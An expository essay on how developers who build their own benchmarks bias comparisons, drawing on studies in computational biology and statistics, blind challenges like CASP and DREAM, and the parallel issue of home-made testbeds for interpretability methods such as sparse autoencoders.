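# When the developers of a method also build its benchmark: evidence from computational biology and statistics, and the case of interpretability

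## What it means to test a method on a benchmark of one's own

In computational science, a method is a procedure for analysing data, such as a statistical test, a program that sorts cells into types or an algorithm that predicts which patients will relapse. A benchmark helps users choose between methods for the same task by running them on the same data and scoring the results in the same way. Very often, the person who runs the benchmark has invented one of the methods and has also chosen the data, the competing methods and the score. Statisticians and computational biologists have studied the effects of this double role since about 2009. It can also arise in interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, because a group with a new method may build the small network on which it tests the method.

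### Method papers

*Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* (Boulesteix, 2015) uses the term "methodological papers" for articles devoted mainly to developing and testing a computational method that other researchers will later use on other data. Any biological question is secondary. PLOS Computational Biology has a Methods section for such papers, and according to its advice to authors, *How to Write a Presubmission Inquiry*, their innovation should centre on the computational method.

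A method paper has an unusual burden of proof because its claim is about data that its authors have never seen. Boulesteix argues that plausible results on one data set do not meet this burden, because nobody has yet shown that the procedure behind them is valid. The authors also need to compare their method with the best existing ones, since users have no reason to switch if an older method does the same task better.

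Editors and referees have turned this reasoning into a requirement. Under Genome Biology's criteria for *Method* articles, authors should, where possible, demonstrate a clear advance over the state of the art by comparing their method with existing ones on the same data. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, name Bioinformatics, BMC Bioinformatics and Nucleic Acids Research as journals that require a comparison, and their title has become a term for the position of authors who must judge their own method against its rivals. It is difficult to leave the comparison to other people, because hardly anyone else knows the new method when it is published. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, also complain that many researchers and most journal editors find articles that only compare existing methods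 less exciting than articles that propose new ones.

### The study design

Whoever runs a comparison has to choose the data sets, the competing methods and the evaluation criteria. Together these make up the study design.

Suppose a statistician has devised a new test for genes whose activity differs between two groups of people, forty with a disease and forty without. A laboratory has measured 10,000 genes in each person. The usual method is the t-test, which compares the difference between the two group averages with the variation within the groups, one gene at a time. To show that her test is better, the statistician must choose among what may be many suitable data sets, large and small, from blood and from tumours. The choice matters because, as Boulesteix points out, the relative performance of two methods may depend on the size of the data set. She must also choose which methods to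 compare with hers, such as the plain t-test and its later refinements, and which version and settings of each to use. An obsolete version or a badly chosen setting makes an existing method perform worse, so the new test looks better by comparison.

The criterion can decide the result even when everything else stays fixed. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 genes truly differ. The new test flags 500 genes, 400 of them correctly, so it finds 40 per cent of the genes that differ, but 20 per cent of its list is wrong. The t-test flags 250 genes, 240 of them correctly, so it finds only 24 per cent of the genes that differ, but just 4 per cent of its list is wrong. A biologist who plans an expensive experiment on every flagged gene would prefer the t-test, while one who wants to miss as few genes as possible would prefer the new test. Both criteria are legitimate, and the statistician has to decide which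 one to report in the abstract.

*Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) draws an analogy with clinical trials, in which data sets correspond to patients and methods to treatments. On that analogy, a method paper resembles a drug trial in which the drug's inventor enrols the patients, chooses the competing drug and its dose, and defines recovery.

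### Simulated data and planted answers

The example assumed that 1,000 genes truly differ. With real patients, nobody knows how many genes differ or which ones. Some methods can still be checked against real outcomes. A prediction of relapse, for example, can be compared with what later happens to the patient. There is no such check for a test of whether a gene differs, which is why Boulesteix and colleagues (2017) regard simulation as indispensable for methods of that type.

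*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) defines simulation studies as computer experiments that create data by pseudo-random sampling. Their strength is that the experimenter knows some of the truth because she generated the data. The statistician might decide that there will be 10,000 genes and that 1,000 of them will differ between the groups, each by an amount she fixes. The computer then draws 10,000 values from a bell curve for each of eighty imaginary patients, shifting the curve for the 1,000 chosen genes if the patient is in the diseased group. She runs both tests, checks the genes they flag against her own list, and repeats this many times with fresh random numbers.

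The rule that produces such data is called the data-generating process or the data-generating mechanism, and *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* treats the two names as equivalent. It includes the structure that a method is supposed to recover, which in the example is the list of 1,000 genes. This list is a planted ground truth, a correct answer that the builders know because they put it there. A testbed is a data set or model built to test methods, usually with a planted ground truth.

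With testbeds of this kind, the experimenter can vary the number of patients or the strength of the signal at will and produce as much data as the computer allows. Boulesteix and colleagues (2017) liken simulations to laboratory and animal studies in medicine, which also give the experimenter control but leave doubt about what will happen in more complicated real-world conditions.

Whoever writes a simulator must decide whether the measurements follow a bell curve or include occasional extreme values, whether genes vary independently or in groups, how many genes differ, and by how much. In real data these are open questions about biology. The choices can determine which method wins. Suppose the t-test is compared with a test that uses only the rank order of the measurements. The t-test has a slight advantage on bell-shaped data, but the rank test does better when there are enough extreme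 values, because one extreme measurement can distort an average but moves a rank very little. A statistician who favours either test can therefore write a reasonable simulator in which it wins, possibly without noticing that she has done so. Boulesteix accordingly advises authors not to limit themselves to artificial data that exactly match the assumptions of their own method.

Morris and colleagues ask whether the data-generating mechanism favours certain methods, and how anyone could check. A common defence is to point to real data that motivated the simulation. They also reviewed the 2015 volume of Statistics in Medicine, in which 199 of the 264 research articles contained at least one simulation study. The three reviewers drew 100 of these at random and found that 97 generated their data from an explicit mathematical model. Of those 97, 27 took the model's parameter values from real data,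 one did so partly, and 69 used no data for this purpose. Using no data does not make the 69 simulations unfair, but it shows how much usually depends on the authors' judgement.

Real data can narrow this freedom. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* describes plasmode simulation, in which part of the data is real and the researcher specifies the rest. The statistician could take measurements from forty healthy people, split the people at random into two groups of twenty, and raise the values of some genes in one group. The scatter of the measurements and the links between genes would then be real, but she would still choose which genes to alter and by how much.

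Developers can still reasonably test a method on their own simulation. Morris and colleagues distinguish proof-of-concept studies, which show that a method is viable in some setting, from studies that try to find the settings in which it breaks. It is sensible to begin a proof of concept with data that suit the method, because a method that fails on such data is unlikely to succeed elsewhere. It becomes a problem when authors present the same data as evidence that their method is generally better than others.

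An introducing comparison is one made in the paper that proposes one of the compared methods. A neutral comparison study is done for the sake of the comparison itself, by authors who favour none of the methods and know them about equally well. Some comparisons fall in between. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) imagine a paper that introduces method B and compares it with an older method A, followed by a paper that introduces method C and compares it with both. They count the later paper as neutral about A and B, since its authors have a stake only in C. It is still not a fully neutral comparison study, because its main purpose is to present C.

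### Interpretability and its missing answer key

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its inner workings consist of very long lists of numbers, called activations, which change with every input. Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer these workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and intervene on the network to test those predictions. One thing they look for is a circuit, a part of the network's internal computation whose components and connections together cause a particular behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb after a plural subject.

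The variables are usually features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog" (both examples are from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the simplest mathematical model, each feature *i* has a value *f<sub>i</sub>* and a direction *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the activations at one point in the network are the sum *h* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *f<sub>d</sub>w<sub>d</sub>*. If *h* has *m* dimensions, only *m* directions can be at right angles to one another. In superposition, the network represents more than *m* features by using directions that overlap. This can work because most features are absent most of the time. For example, two features that are each usually zero and otherwise positive can share the single number *h* = *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>.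 If *h* is 3, the first feature probably has the value 3 and the second is probably absent; if *h* is −2, the second probably has the value 2. This reading is wrong only when both features are present at once. Shi and colleagues report that, as such features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers almost all the variation in both, while the best linear decoder recovers half.

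Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts to separate these features. It is trained to approximate the activations *h* as a combination of a few learned directions, chosen from a set that usually has more directions than *h* has dimensions. It computes a list of coefficients *z*, known as latents, from *h* and adds up the learned directions in those proportions to get the approximation *ĥ*. In the original recipe, training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖<sub>1</sub>. The first term penalises errors in the approximation and the second penalises large or numerous coefficients, with λ setting the balance between them. The hope, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that the learned directions will line up with the feature directions of the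 network being studied.

It is very hard to say whether they do in a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. Researchers therefore use indirect checks. They test whether a description in words predicts when a latent is active, or put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that, on the second check, GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents inserted performed like a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's computation. That figure measures what the reconstruction loses, not whether any particular latent corresponds to something the model uses. Shi and colleagues note that the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, warn that 30 million latents would not establish that 30 million features exist.

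Researchers get around this problem as statisticians did with genes, by building something whose answer they know. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes an influential example, "Toy Models of Superposition", which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. They trained very small networks on data with known features, in a setting designed to produce superposition. Other testbeds replace the trained network with artificial activations. Their builders fix the feature directions, draw feature values at random, and add up the directions weighted by those values. They then compare the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns with the ones they fixed. Researchers also use networks trained on the move records of chess or Othello games, for which the board position provides part of the answer.

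Shi and colleagues caution that success on artificial activations shows only that a method can recover features from the chosen generator. Extending this conclusion to a trained network would require knowing how the network's features are distributed and represented, which is what the method was meant to find out. The builder of the generator decides how many features there are, how often each occurs, whether some come in families, and whether activations are sums of directions. These decisions resemble the statistician's choice of a bell curve, and a group that has designed its method around certain assumptions may well find the same assumptions natural when it designs the testbed.

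If the choice of who builds a benchmark affects the result, a method that wins in its developers' own comparison should lose part of its lead when other people choose the data, the competing methods and the criteria. Otherwise, the lead should stay roughly the same. A smaller lead still needs careful interpretation, because the developers may have tested the method on the problems they designed it for, and later authors may have tested it on different ones.

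## How the bias was demonstrated and named, 2009 to 2011

The first studies of this problem concerned classifiers, programs that assign each patient to a group, such as relapse or no relapse. A classifier's error rate is the share of patients it puts in the wrong group. In the 2000s many statisticians were developing classifiers that used the activity of thousands of genes. In 2009 the editors of the journal Bioinformatics warned that researchers who keep refining a method on the same data end up fitting it to those data. Two research groups then examined how much of a classifier's reported performance could be due to its developers' choices.

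### Reporting only the best data sets

Yousefi and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias when using real data sets to analyze classification performance*, studied what happens when authors test a new classifier on real data sets and report only the best results. Gene studies often include few patients, so a measured error rate may be well above or below the classifier's long-run rate. An author who picks the lowest measured rate is therefore selecting partly for luck.

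A hypothetical example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 30 per cent of patients in the long run, and its measured error rate on a single data set is normally distributed around 30 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An author who tests it on one data set will report 30 per cent on average. If she tests it on five data sets and reports only the lowest error rate, the average falls to about 24 per cent, and with ten data sets it falls to about 22 per cent. A rival classifier with a true error rate of 27 per cent, reported without this selection, would then look worse than hers although it is better. She can avoid this bias by reporting all the results.

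### Tuning a classifier until it looks superior

Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010), in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics*, deliberately made a disappointing method look good. They distinguished four things an author can optimise: the data set, the settings of the analysis, the choice of competing methods, and the details of the new method. They suspected that most researchers, possibly including themselves, do some of this without noticing.

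Their classifier was a plausible form of linear discriminant analysis. This method describes each group of patients by the average activity of every gene and by a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of genes varies together, and assigns a new patient to the group that fits best. With many genes and few patients, the measured matrix *S* is too unreliable to use on its own, so statisticians blend it with a simpler matrix *T*, using λ*T* + (1 − λ)*S*, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The new idea was to build *T* from KEGG, a public database of biological pathways, by giving genes that share a pathway a common correlation and all other pairs a correlation of zero.

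This idea left many decisions open. About half the genes in each data set belonged to no pathway in the database, and others belonged to several. The researchers could keep or drop the genes with no pathway, and they could drop those with several or assign each to its smallest or largest pathway. They could also treat negative or weak correlations differently. These choices gave them ten variants besides the original method. None was outlandish, and another group had already used the smallest-pathway and largest-pathway rules in published work.

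They tested the method on four public data sets, two on leukaemia and one each on breast and prostate cancer. They first had to select a limited number of genes, and tried three selection procedures with 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 genes each, for twelve settings in all. They estimated error rates by cross-validation, training the classifier on four fifths of the patients, testing it on the rest, and rotating until every patient had been in the test set.

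For each data set, they first picked the setting in which the original method had its lowest error rate, and then the variant that did best in that setting. On the smaller leukaemia data set, which had only 22 patients, the original method's error rate ranged from 15.9 to 27.4 per cent across the twelve settings, and the best variant lowered it to 12.9 per cent. There were five comparisons with rival methods on each data set, and the tuned versions won 18 of the 20.

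The size of the improvement depended heavily on which method was used for comparison. On the 22 patients, the tuned method was only 1.7 percentage points better than a close relative that ignored correlations between genes in its *T*, but 26.9 points better than a support vector machine, a widely used standard classifier. An author who reported only the second comparison, and only on this data set, could have claimed a very large improvement.

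Jelizarow and colleagues then took the variant and setting that they had chosen on each data set and applied them to the other three.

| Data set | Patients | Error rate when tuned on the same data | Error rates when tuned on each of the other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia (larger) | 72 | 2.5% | 2.9%, 3.3%, 7.9% |
| Leukaemia (smaller) | 22 | 12.9% | 18.0%, 22.1%, 27.4% |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 34.2% | 34.5%, 36.3%, 38.4% |
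| Prostate cancer | 102 | 7.8% | 11.5%, 14.1%, 15.2% |

All twelve error rates in the last column are higher than the tuned rate beside them. On the prostate data, where the support vector machine had an error rate of 10.0 per cent, the new method went from 2.2 points better to between 1.5 and 5.2 points worse. Error rates changed least on the breast cancer data, which had the most patients. Two of the three versions tuned on other data still had lower error rates there than four of the five rivals, so tuning may not explain every lead. However, no variant was best on every data set, and genes that shared a pathway did not seem noticeably more correlated than other genes, which undermines the reason for expecting the method to work. The researchers concluded that the method did not improve the error rate.

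They recommended testing a finished method on data that played no part in its development. Cross-validation on a single data set could in theory serve the same purpose, but only if researchers repeated the whole search for a good variant inside it. In practice, researchers try variants one after another over months, change course after a conference, and forget some of the versions they rejected.

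Fresh data do not remove every bias, however. If a competitor's program runs badly because of a technical fault, researchers tend to accept the result, whereas they would look for the error if their own program had failed. The fault then remains, and the competitor's program does badly on the new data as well.

Jelizarow and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to small samples and thought it would disappear with hundreds of thousands of patients. That is plausible for the part of the bias that comes from luck. But more data would not correct for a simulator that suits its author's method, and Jelizarow and colleagues themselves warned that authors can optimise simulations too, consciously or not.

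### The survey of 57 papers

A deliberate demonstration shows what authors could do, but not how often published comparisons favour the authors' own methods. Norel and colleagues addressed this in their 2011 letter on the self-assessment trap by surveying 57 papers from 22 journals in which authors had assessed their own methods. They sorted the papers by the number of performance metrics each used to compare methods.

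| Metrics used | Papers | Authors' method best on all metrics and all data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 19 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 39 |

The authors' method was the outright best in 68 per cent of the 57 papers. This was the result in 32 of the 40 papers that used one or two metrics, but in only 7 of the 17 that used three or more. None of the papers presented its method as good but not the best.

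Norel and colleagues attributed much of this to selective reporting, in which authors show their method in the niche where it outperforms others. They added that the choice of metrics can drastically change which method ranks first. Authors may do this inadvertently, but the letter also mentioned cases of hidden information and undisclosed shortcuts, and compared them with an earlier dispute over the reporting of supercomputer speeds.

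The fall in the success rate with more metrics is weaker evidence than it looks, because winning on five metrics is harder than winning on one. Suppose a method has a 76 per cent chance of winning on any single metric, as in the first row of the table, and the metrics are independent. Its chance of winning on all of them would be 44 per cent with three metrics and 25 per cent with five. About six of the 17 papers with three or more metrics should then report a complete win, and the survey found seven. Real metrics are often correlated, which would raise the expected number, but 17 papers are too few to detect a modest difference. So the same pattern could have appeared even if all the authors had chosen their metrics without looking at the results.

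The lack of runners-up is more striking. Norel and colleagues also found nine papers whose methods other people had assessed. Four of these methods ranked first, and five ranked high but not first. Nine papers are too few to compare rates reliably, particularly as they concern different methods from the other 57. But they do show that a method assessed by others could be published without ranking first.

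One remedy the authors defend in the letter is publishing methods that are good but not the best. If a journal accepted such papers, its contributors would have less reason to search for a comparison that their method wins. The authors also point to community challenges such as CASP, CAPRI and DREAM, in which the developers do not score their own entries.

Ten days after the letter appeared, a post on the blog Simply Statistics described a similar pattern at a conference on genome informatics. Several speakers had presented aligners, programs that work out where short fragments of DNA belong in a genome. In every table, the speaker's own aligner came first and Bowtie, an existing program by Ben Langmead, came second. The blogger jokingly concluded that Bowtie was the best. The speakers had a stake in their own programs but presumably none in Bowtie, so their agreement about Bowtie is more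 credible than the first places they gave themselves. The blogger blamed the speakers for adjusting their assessments, and said that the practice was pervasive in statistics because simulations are so easy to tweak.

### The arithmetic of trying several designs

Such first places can easily arise even when no method is better than the others. If an author compares her method with four equally good methods for the same task, each of the five has a one in five chance of coming first in a fair comparison. But if she can try several study designs and publish one in which her method wins, her chance of reporting a first place is higher than one in five.

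Her method fails to win on a given design with probability 0.8. If the results on different designs are independent, she finds at least one win in *k* designs with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 36 per cent for two designs, 67 per cent for five and 89 per cent for ten. On average, only two of the ten designs would favour her method, but readers would see only one of those two.

Norel and colleagues ask in the subtitle of their letter whether we can all be better than average. Five equally good methods can quite easily each come first in a comparison published by its own developers. If five groups each own one of the methods, and each searches independently through ten designs, the chance that all five can publish a comparison that their own method wins is 0.89<sup>5</sup>, or about 57 per cent.

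However, the designs an author tries are rarely independent. She may use the same data with a different metric, or the same simulator with more patients, and a method that loses on one version will probably lose on the other. If the ten designs consist of five pairs, and both designs in a pair always have the same winner, she has in effect only five tries, and her chance of at least one win falls from 89 to 67 per cent. If all ten always have the same winner, her chance is only 20 per cent.

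For intermediate cases, suppose that with probability *c* all ten designs share one result, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between wins on any two designs is then *c*, and the chance of at least one win is 0.2*c* + 0.89(1 − *c*). A correlation of 0.5 gives about 55 per cent. Other patterns of dependence with the same correlation would give somewhat different figures, but positive correlation of this general kind lowers the chance of finding at least one win.

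Negative correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose there are five kinds of data, and each of the five methods is best on exactly one of them. An author who tries all five kinds is certain to find a win, although her method would win only one time in five on a kind of data chosen at random. This is close to the niche reporting that Norel and colleagues described. The method really is better in its niche, so the win does not depend on small samples or luck, but it is an error to present the niche as typical.

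With five independent designs, the calculation gives almost the same rate of wins as the survey of 57 papers. The match is a coincidence and does not show that authors typically try five designs. The surveyed papers had different numbers of rivals, many of the methods were surely not equally good, and winning on every metric and data set is harder than winning on one design.

### Why frequent wins do not prove bias

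The survey's results could have arisen without bias, because new methods ought to beat old ones if a field is making progress, and authors abandon many ideas that do not work. Suppose every group tries ten ideas, tests each on designs it fixed in advance, and publishes only an idea that beats the existing methods by a wide margin. Every paper would then report a win, and nearly all of those reports would be correct.

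The same explanation could apply to the talks about aligners. Each speaker's program may have been too new to appear in the other speakers' tables. If Bowtie was the best of the established programs and each new one improved on it, honest speakers would all have ranked their own aligner first and Bowtie second.

The survey's 68 per cent figure is not enough to choose between these explanations, because nobody knows how often the authors' methods should have won. One in five is the right standard only if five equally good methods are compared. A better method should win more often, and a field that publishes only its successes could approach 100 per cent without any bias in the choice of designs.

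In their experiment, Jelizarow and colleagues separated the two for a single method by comparing its tuned performance with its performance on other data. To do the same for a whole literature, somebody would have to find pairs of methods that the developers of one method had compared and other people compared again later. Following the same pair matters because even an excellent method loses first place once a better one arrives. Suppose a paper introduces method B and reports that it beats method A. If later authors rank a newer method C first, B second and A third, the original claim still stands. If they rank A above B, the original result may have depended on the study design.

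One such reversal could be due to chance, so a persuasive test would need many pairs. Buchka and colleagues later ran such a test.

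## Neutral comparisons and blind challenges as remedies

There are two main ways to reduce developers' control over a comparison. In a neutral comparison study, other researchers choose the data sets and criteria and run all the methods. Boulesteix and colleagues argued for such studies in 2013, supporting their argument with a survey of what authors conclude about their own methods. In a blind challenge, developers still run their own methods, but the organisers set the task and hide the correct answer until everyone has submitted a prediction. Researchers who predict protein shapes have held blind challenges since 1994, and a similar project for models of living cells began in 2007.

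### The survey of 2013

Boulesteix and colleagues surveyed seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning from 2010 to 2012. They screened the titles of about 5,100 articles and kept 59 on supervised classification, the training of classifiers on labelled examples. Of the 55 that compared two or more methods on real data, 43 were about new methods and 12 compared only existing ones.

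The surveyors sorted the 43 papers by what the authors concluded about their new method. In the first group, the authors claimed that it was generally more accurate than its rivals. In the second, they claimed similar accuracy plus another advantage, such as faster computation or better results in special cases. In the third, they reported similar accuracy and no particular advantage. The groups were about equal in size, with the first slightly larger. No authors concluded that their new method was worse than the existing ones. In 5 of the 12 pure comparisons, the authors named no clear winner.

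These claims are milder than the ones Norel and colleagues had counted, since well over half of the authors did not claim general superiority. But the two surveys measured different things. Norel and colleagues looked at rankings on each metric, while Boulesteix and colleagues relied on the authors' conclusions and admitted that their sorting was highly subjective. The contrast between the 43 papers and the 12 is also less sharp than it looks, because a paper in W3 has no clear winner either.

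The complete absence of failures is harder to explain away. Boulesteix and colleagues say that most researchers, themselves included, probably have more ideas that fail than ideas that work. They imagine ten teams independently trying the same ineffective idea. Eight get poor results and publish nothing, the ninth gets a good result by luck, and the tenth adjusts the method until it outperforms its competitors. Readers then see only two papers, from separate teams, which agree that the idea works.

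### Criteria of neutrality and levels of evidence

Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for a neutral comparison study. Its main focus must be the comparison itself, so it cannot also introduce a promising new method. Its authors must be reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier is likely to be less neutral than someone who has often used several of them as a statistical consultant. Finally, the authors must choose the criteria, methods and data sets rationally, for example by considering only methods used in at least three applied studies.

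Boulesteix and colleagues (2017) later added that a team can meet the equal-experience requirement as a group, and conceded that the conditions are very hard to satisfy.

Both papers compare the evaluation of methods to drug trials. Phase I and II trials are small and test for safety and first signs of benefit, phase III trials compare the drug with existing treatment in many patients, and phase IV trials follow it after approval. Boulesteix and colleagues (2013) ask whether anyone could imagine medical journals that accepted only small phase I and II trials, and they think journals of data analysis come close to this. They would like developers to show that a method is promising and then leave the comparison to other teams.

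The 2017 paper extends the analogy to a ranking of evidence, drawn as a pyramid. A meta-analysis, in the top row below, statistically combines the results of many studies. The "preferred" method is the one that a study's authors introduced, know best or hope will win.

| Level | Evidence from comparisons on real data |
|---|---|
| Highest | Systematic reviews and meta-analyses of high-quality neutral comparison studies |
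| Second | Single neutral comparison studies |
| Third | Systematic reviews and meta-analyses of non-neutral studies, without the results for preferred methods |
| Fourth | Results for the other methods in a single non-neutral study |
| Lowest | Expert opinion, and results for preferred methods in non-neutral studies |

A single method paper's results for existing methods are therefore stronger evidence than its results for the new one. The 2013 paper warns that even those results may be unreliable, because developers spend most of their effort on their own method and may run the others carelessly.

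A neutral study can still use too few data sets. Suppose that one classifier's error rate averages 3 percentage points lower than another's, and that this difference varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 7 points. The average difference over *N* data sets then has a standard error of 7/√*N*. With five data sets, the median in the 2013 survey, the standard error is 3.1 points, which is larger than the difference. Boulesteix and colleagues (2017) report that a study would need 43 data sets for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Of the eight comparisons of existing classifiers for gene data that they looked at, one used 65 data sets, one used 22, and the other six used between 2 and 11.

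### From CASP to DREAM

Participants in a blind challenge do not need to be neutral about their own methods, provided that they do not know the answer.

The model for such challenges in biology is CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and by the early 1990s several groups had developed methods for predicting the shape from the sequence. These methods seemed to be improving quickly, but the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP1* explains that it was unclear what they could do. In 1994 a team led by John Moult of the University of Maryland Biotechnology Institute asked experimental laboratories which protein structures they were about to solve. The laboratories supplied 33 targets, and 35 groups submitted about 135 predictions. Three independent teams assessed the results, one for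 each category of prediction.

Because the structures were not yet public, nobody could adjust a method to fit them. CASP has continued every two years. According to Proteopedia's *CASP*, the 2020 round documented the breakthrough of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. That claim was easier to believe because AlphaFold2's developers had not built the benchmark.

DREAM, the Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods, adapted the format to systems biology, which studies how genes and proteins regulate one another. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010) describes its third round, DREAM3. The organisers posted four challenges on 15 June 2008, after removing identifying details from the data where necessary. Forty teams submitted 413 predictions on 15 September. The organisers scored them against the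 withheld answers without regard to who had made them or how, and posted anonymous results on 15 October.

In one challenge, teams had to predict gene activity in yeast. Neil Clarke of the Genome Institute of Singapore had measured it in a normal strain and in three strains that each lacked one regulatory gene. He took measurements at eight times over two hours, as a chemical starved the cells of an amino acid. The organisers released these data except for the values of 50 genes in one of the altered strains, and teams had to rank those genes from most activated to most repressed at each of the eight times. The organisers then calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and on average 0 for a random one, and estimated the probability that random guessing would do as well. Nine teams entered. Two did clearly better than the others,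 and the probability for each was less than a tenth of that for the team in third place.

### What one winning team learned

Mika Gustafsson and Michael Hörnquist of Linköping University formed one of the two best teams. As they describe in *Gene Expression Prediction by Soft Integration and the Elastic Net* (2010), they developed their method on the three complete strains by hiding some of the values from the program and predicting them from the rest. The final version reached a rank correlation of 0.857 in these internal tests and 0.624 on the hidden strain.

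This drop may not all be due to over-optimism. Clarke had chosen some of the 50 genes because they behaved surprisingly in the hidden strain, so the real task was probably harder than the internal tests. Gustafsson and Hörnquist say that they do not know the full explanation. When they later applied earlier versions of their method to the hidden strain, they found that each main refinement had helped there too, raising the correlation from 0.535 to 0.620, 0.623 and finally 0.624. But a variant they had rejected early on, because it did worse in their internal tests (0.663 against 0.712), would have done better than the chosen one on the hidden strain (0.609 against 0.535).

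Gustafsson and Hörnquist valued the challenge because nobody knew the answer beforehand. They argue that if one laboratory both develops an algorithm and carries out the experiments that test it, the algorithm has probably been tuned to the expected outcome. Such tuning was impossible in DREAM while the answer was hidden. After the organisers released it, Gustafsson and Hörnquist could think of several possible improvements to their method, but they decided to wait for the next round because a better score might now come from fitting the known answer. Jianhua Ruan, who had entered the other leading prediction, presented a stronger version of his method after the release. It may well be better, but the DREAM3 data can no longer provide a blind test of it.

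### Best teams and best algorithms

The most popular DREAM3 challenge, with 29 teams, used simulated data. Daniel Marbach of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne took parts of the known gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, simulated how gene activity would change when each gene was deleted or weakened, and added random measurement error. The teams had to work out which genes regulated which others in networks of 10, 50 and 100 genes. On one of the two measures of accuracy, 26 of the 29 teams did no better than chance on the 10-gene networks, and 8 of the 22 teams that entered the 100-gene networks did no better than chance there.

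After the deadline, Prill and colleagues tried a very simple rule. To judge whether gene A regulates gene B, they took B's activity in the strain without A, subtracted B's average activity over all strains, and divided by its standard deviation:

*z* = (*x*<sub>B, without A</sub> − *μ*<sub>B</sub>) / *σ*<sub>B</sub>

A large value of *z*, positive or negative, suggests that A regulates B. This rule would have come second on the smallest networks, first on the middle ones and joint first on the largest. The organisers already had the answers when they tried it, so this was not a blind result, and they did not recommend the rule for general use. It worked because, in Marbach's simulation, deleting a gene strongly affected the genes it directly regulated and had little effect on the rest.

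The organisers also tested a well-respected published algorithm, which they did not name, and it did no better than chance. The algorithm looks for linked genes whose activity rises and falls together under many conditions. The simulated data contained almost no such pattern, although some real data do.

Even when the answer is hidden, therefore, the way the data are generated can determine which method wins. Prill and colleagues concluded that DREAM identifies the best teams on particular challenges, not the best algorithms. Consistent with this, the teams that scored well on the previous round's 50-gene networks did not score well on those of DREAM3, for which different people had generated the data and added measurement noise. Some teams may also have changed their methods between rounds.

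Organisers can also make plain mistakes. In another DREAM3 challenge, seven teams had to match four sets of measurements to proteins in a diagram. The instructions implied that each measurement referred to a single form of a protein, but two covered the active and inactive forms together. No team identified more than two of the four correctly, and the organisers named no winner. They learned of the error after the conference, when participants questioned the scientist who had supplied the data.

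### A blind comparison by two groups

A neutral comparison can also hide the correct answer from the analysts, as blind challenges do. Kreutz and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Blind and Independent Benchmark Study for Detecting Differentially Methylated Regions*. They tested programs that search for regions of DNA where methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active, differs between two groups of samples. One team simulated the data and another analysed them, so the analysts could not adjust a program's settings to fit the planted regions.

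To make the simulations realistic, Kreutz and colleagues first measured the properties of real data from four plants, including the amount of noise and the lengths of the methylated regions. They then created artificial data with similar properties and ran seven programs on them. Metilene did best in most settings. Since the best choice depended on the data, they also provided a decision tree for choosing a program.

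metilene's developers had introduced it as a fast and sensitive program. In *metilene*, the paper that presented it, they compared it with two of the same rivals, MOABS and BSmooth. Their *Supplemental Information* (2015) explains that they simulated the test regions themselves, on human chromosome 10. This was an introducing comparison on a home-made testbed, at the bottom of the 2017 pyramid, yet the later blind comparison also favoured metilene, on data modelled on plants. A low grade of evidence means that a claim needs checking, and sometimes the claim passes.

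### Expertise, incentives and arbitrary choices

People who favour none of the methods may not be expert in any of them, and a good program can perform poorly if they misuse it. Boulesteix and colleagues (2017) answer that a team can be balanced even if its individual members are not. They point to a comparison of two curve-fitting techniques, splines and fractional polynomials, whose authors included experts in both. But if each expert runs only the familiar method, nobody can separate the quality of the method from the skill of the person, so the experts would need to run the unfamiliar methods too. A comparison by ordinary users would also be informative, because many users are not experts and some methods may suffer more than others from inexperienced use.

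The 2017 paper also suggests blinding the people who check for errors. During the study, the programs go by letters such as A, B and C, and the checkers do not see messages that would reveal which is which. If program B does unexpectedly badly, they must decide whether to look for a fault without knowing whether B is a colleague's program or a competitor's. This would counter the unequal search for errors that Jelizarow and colleagues had described. Blind challenges need this less, because each team runs its own program and has a strong reason to fix any faults.

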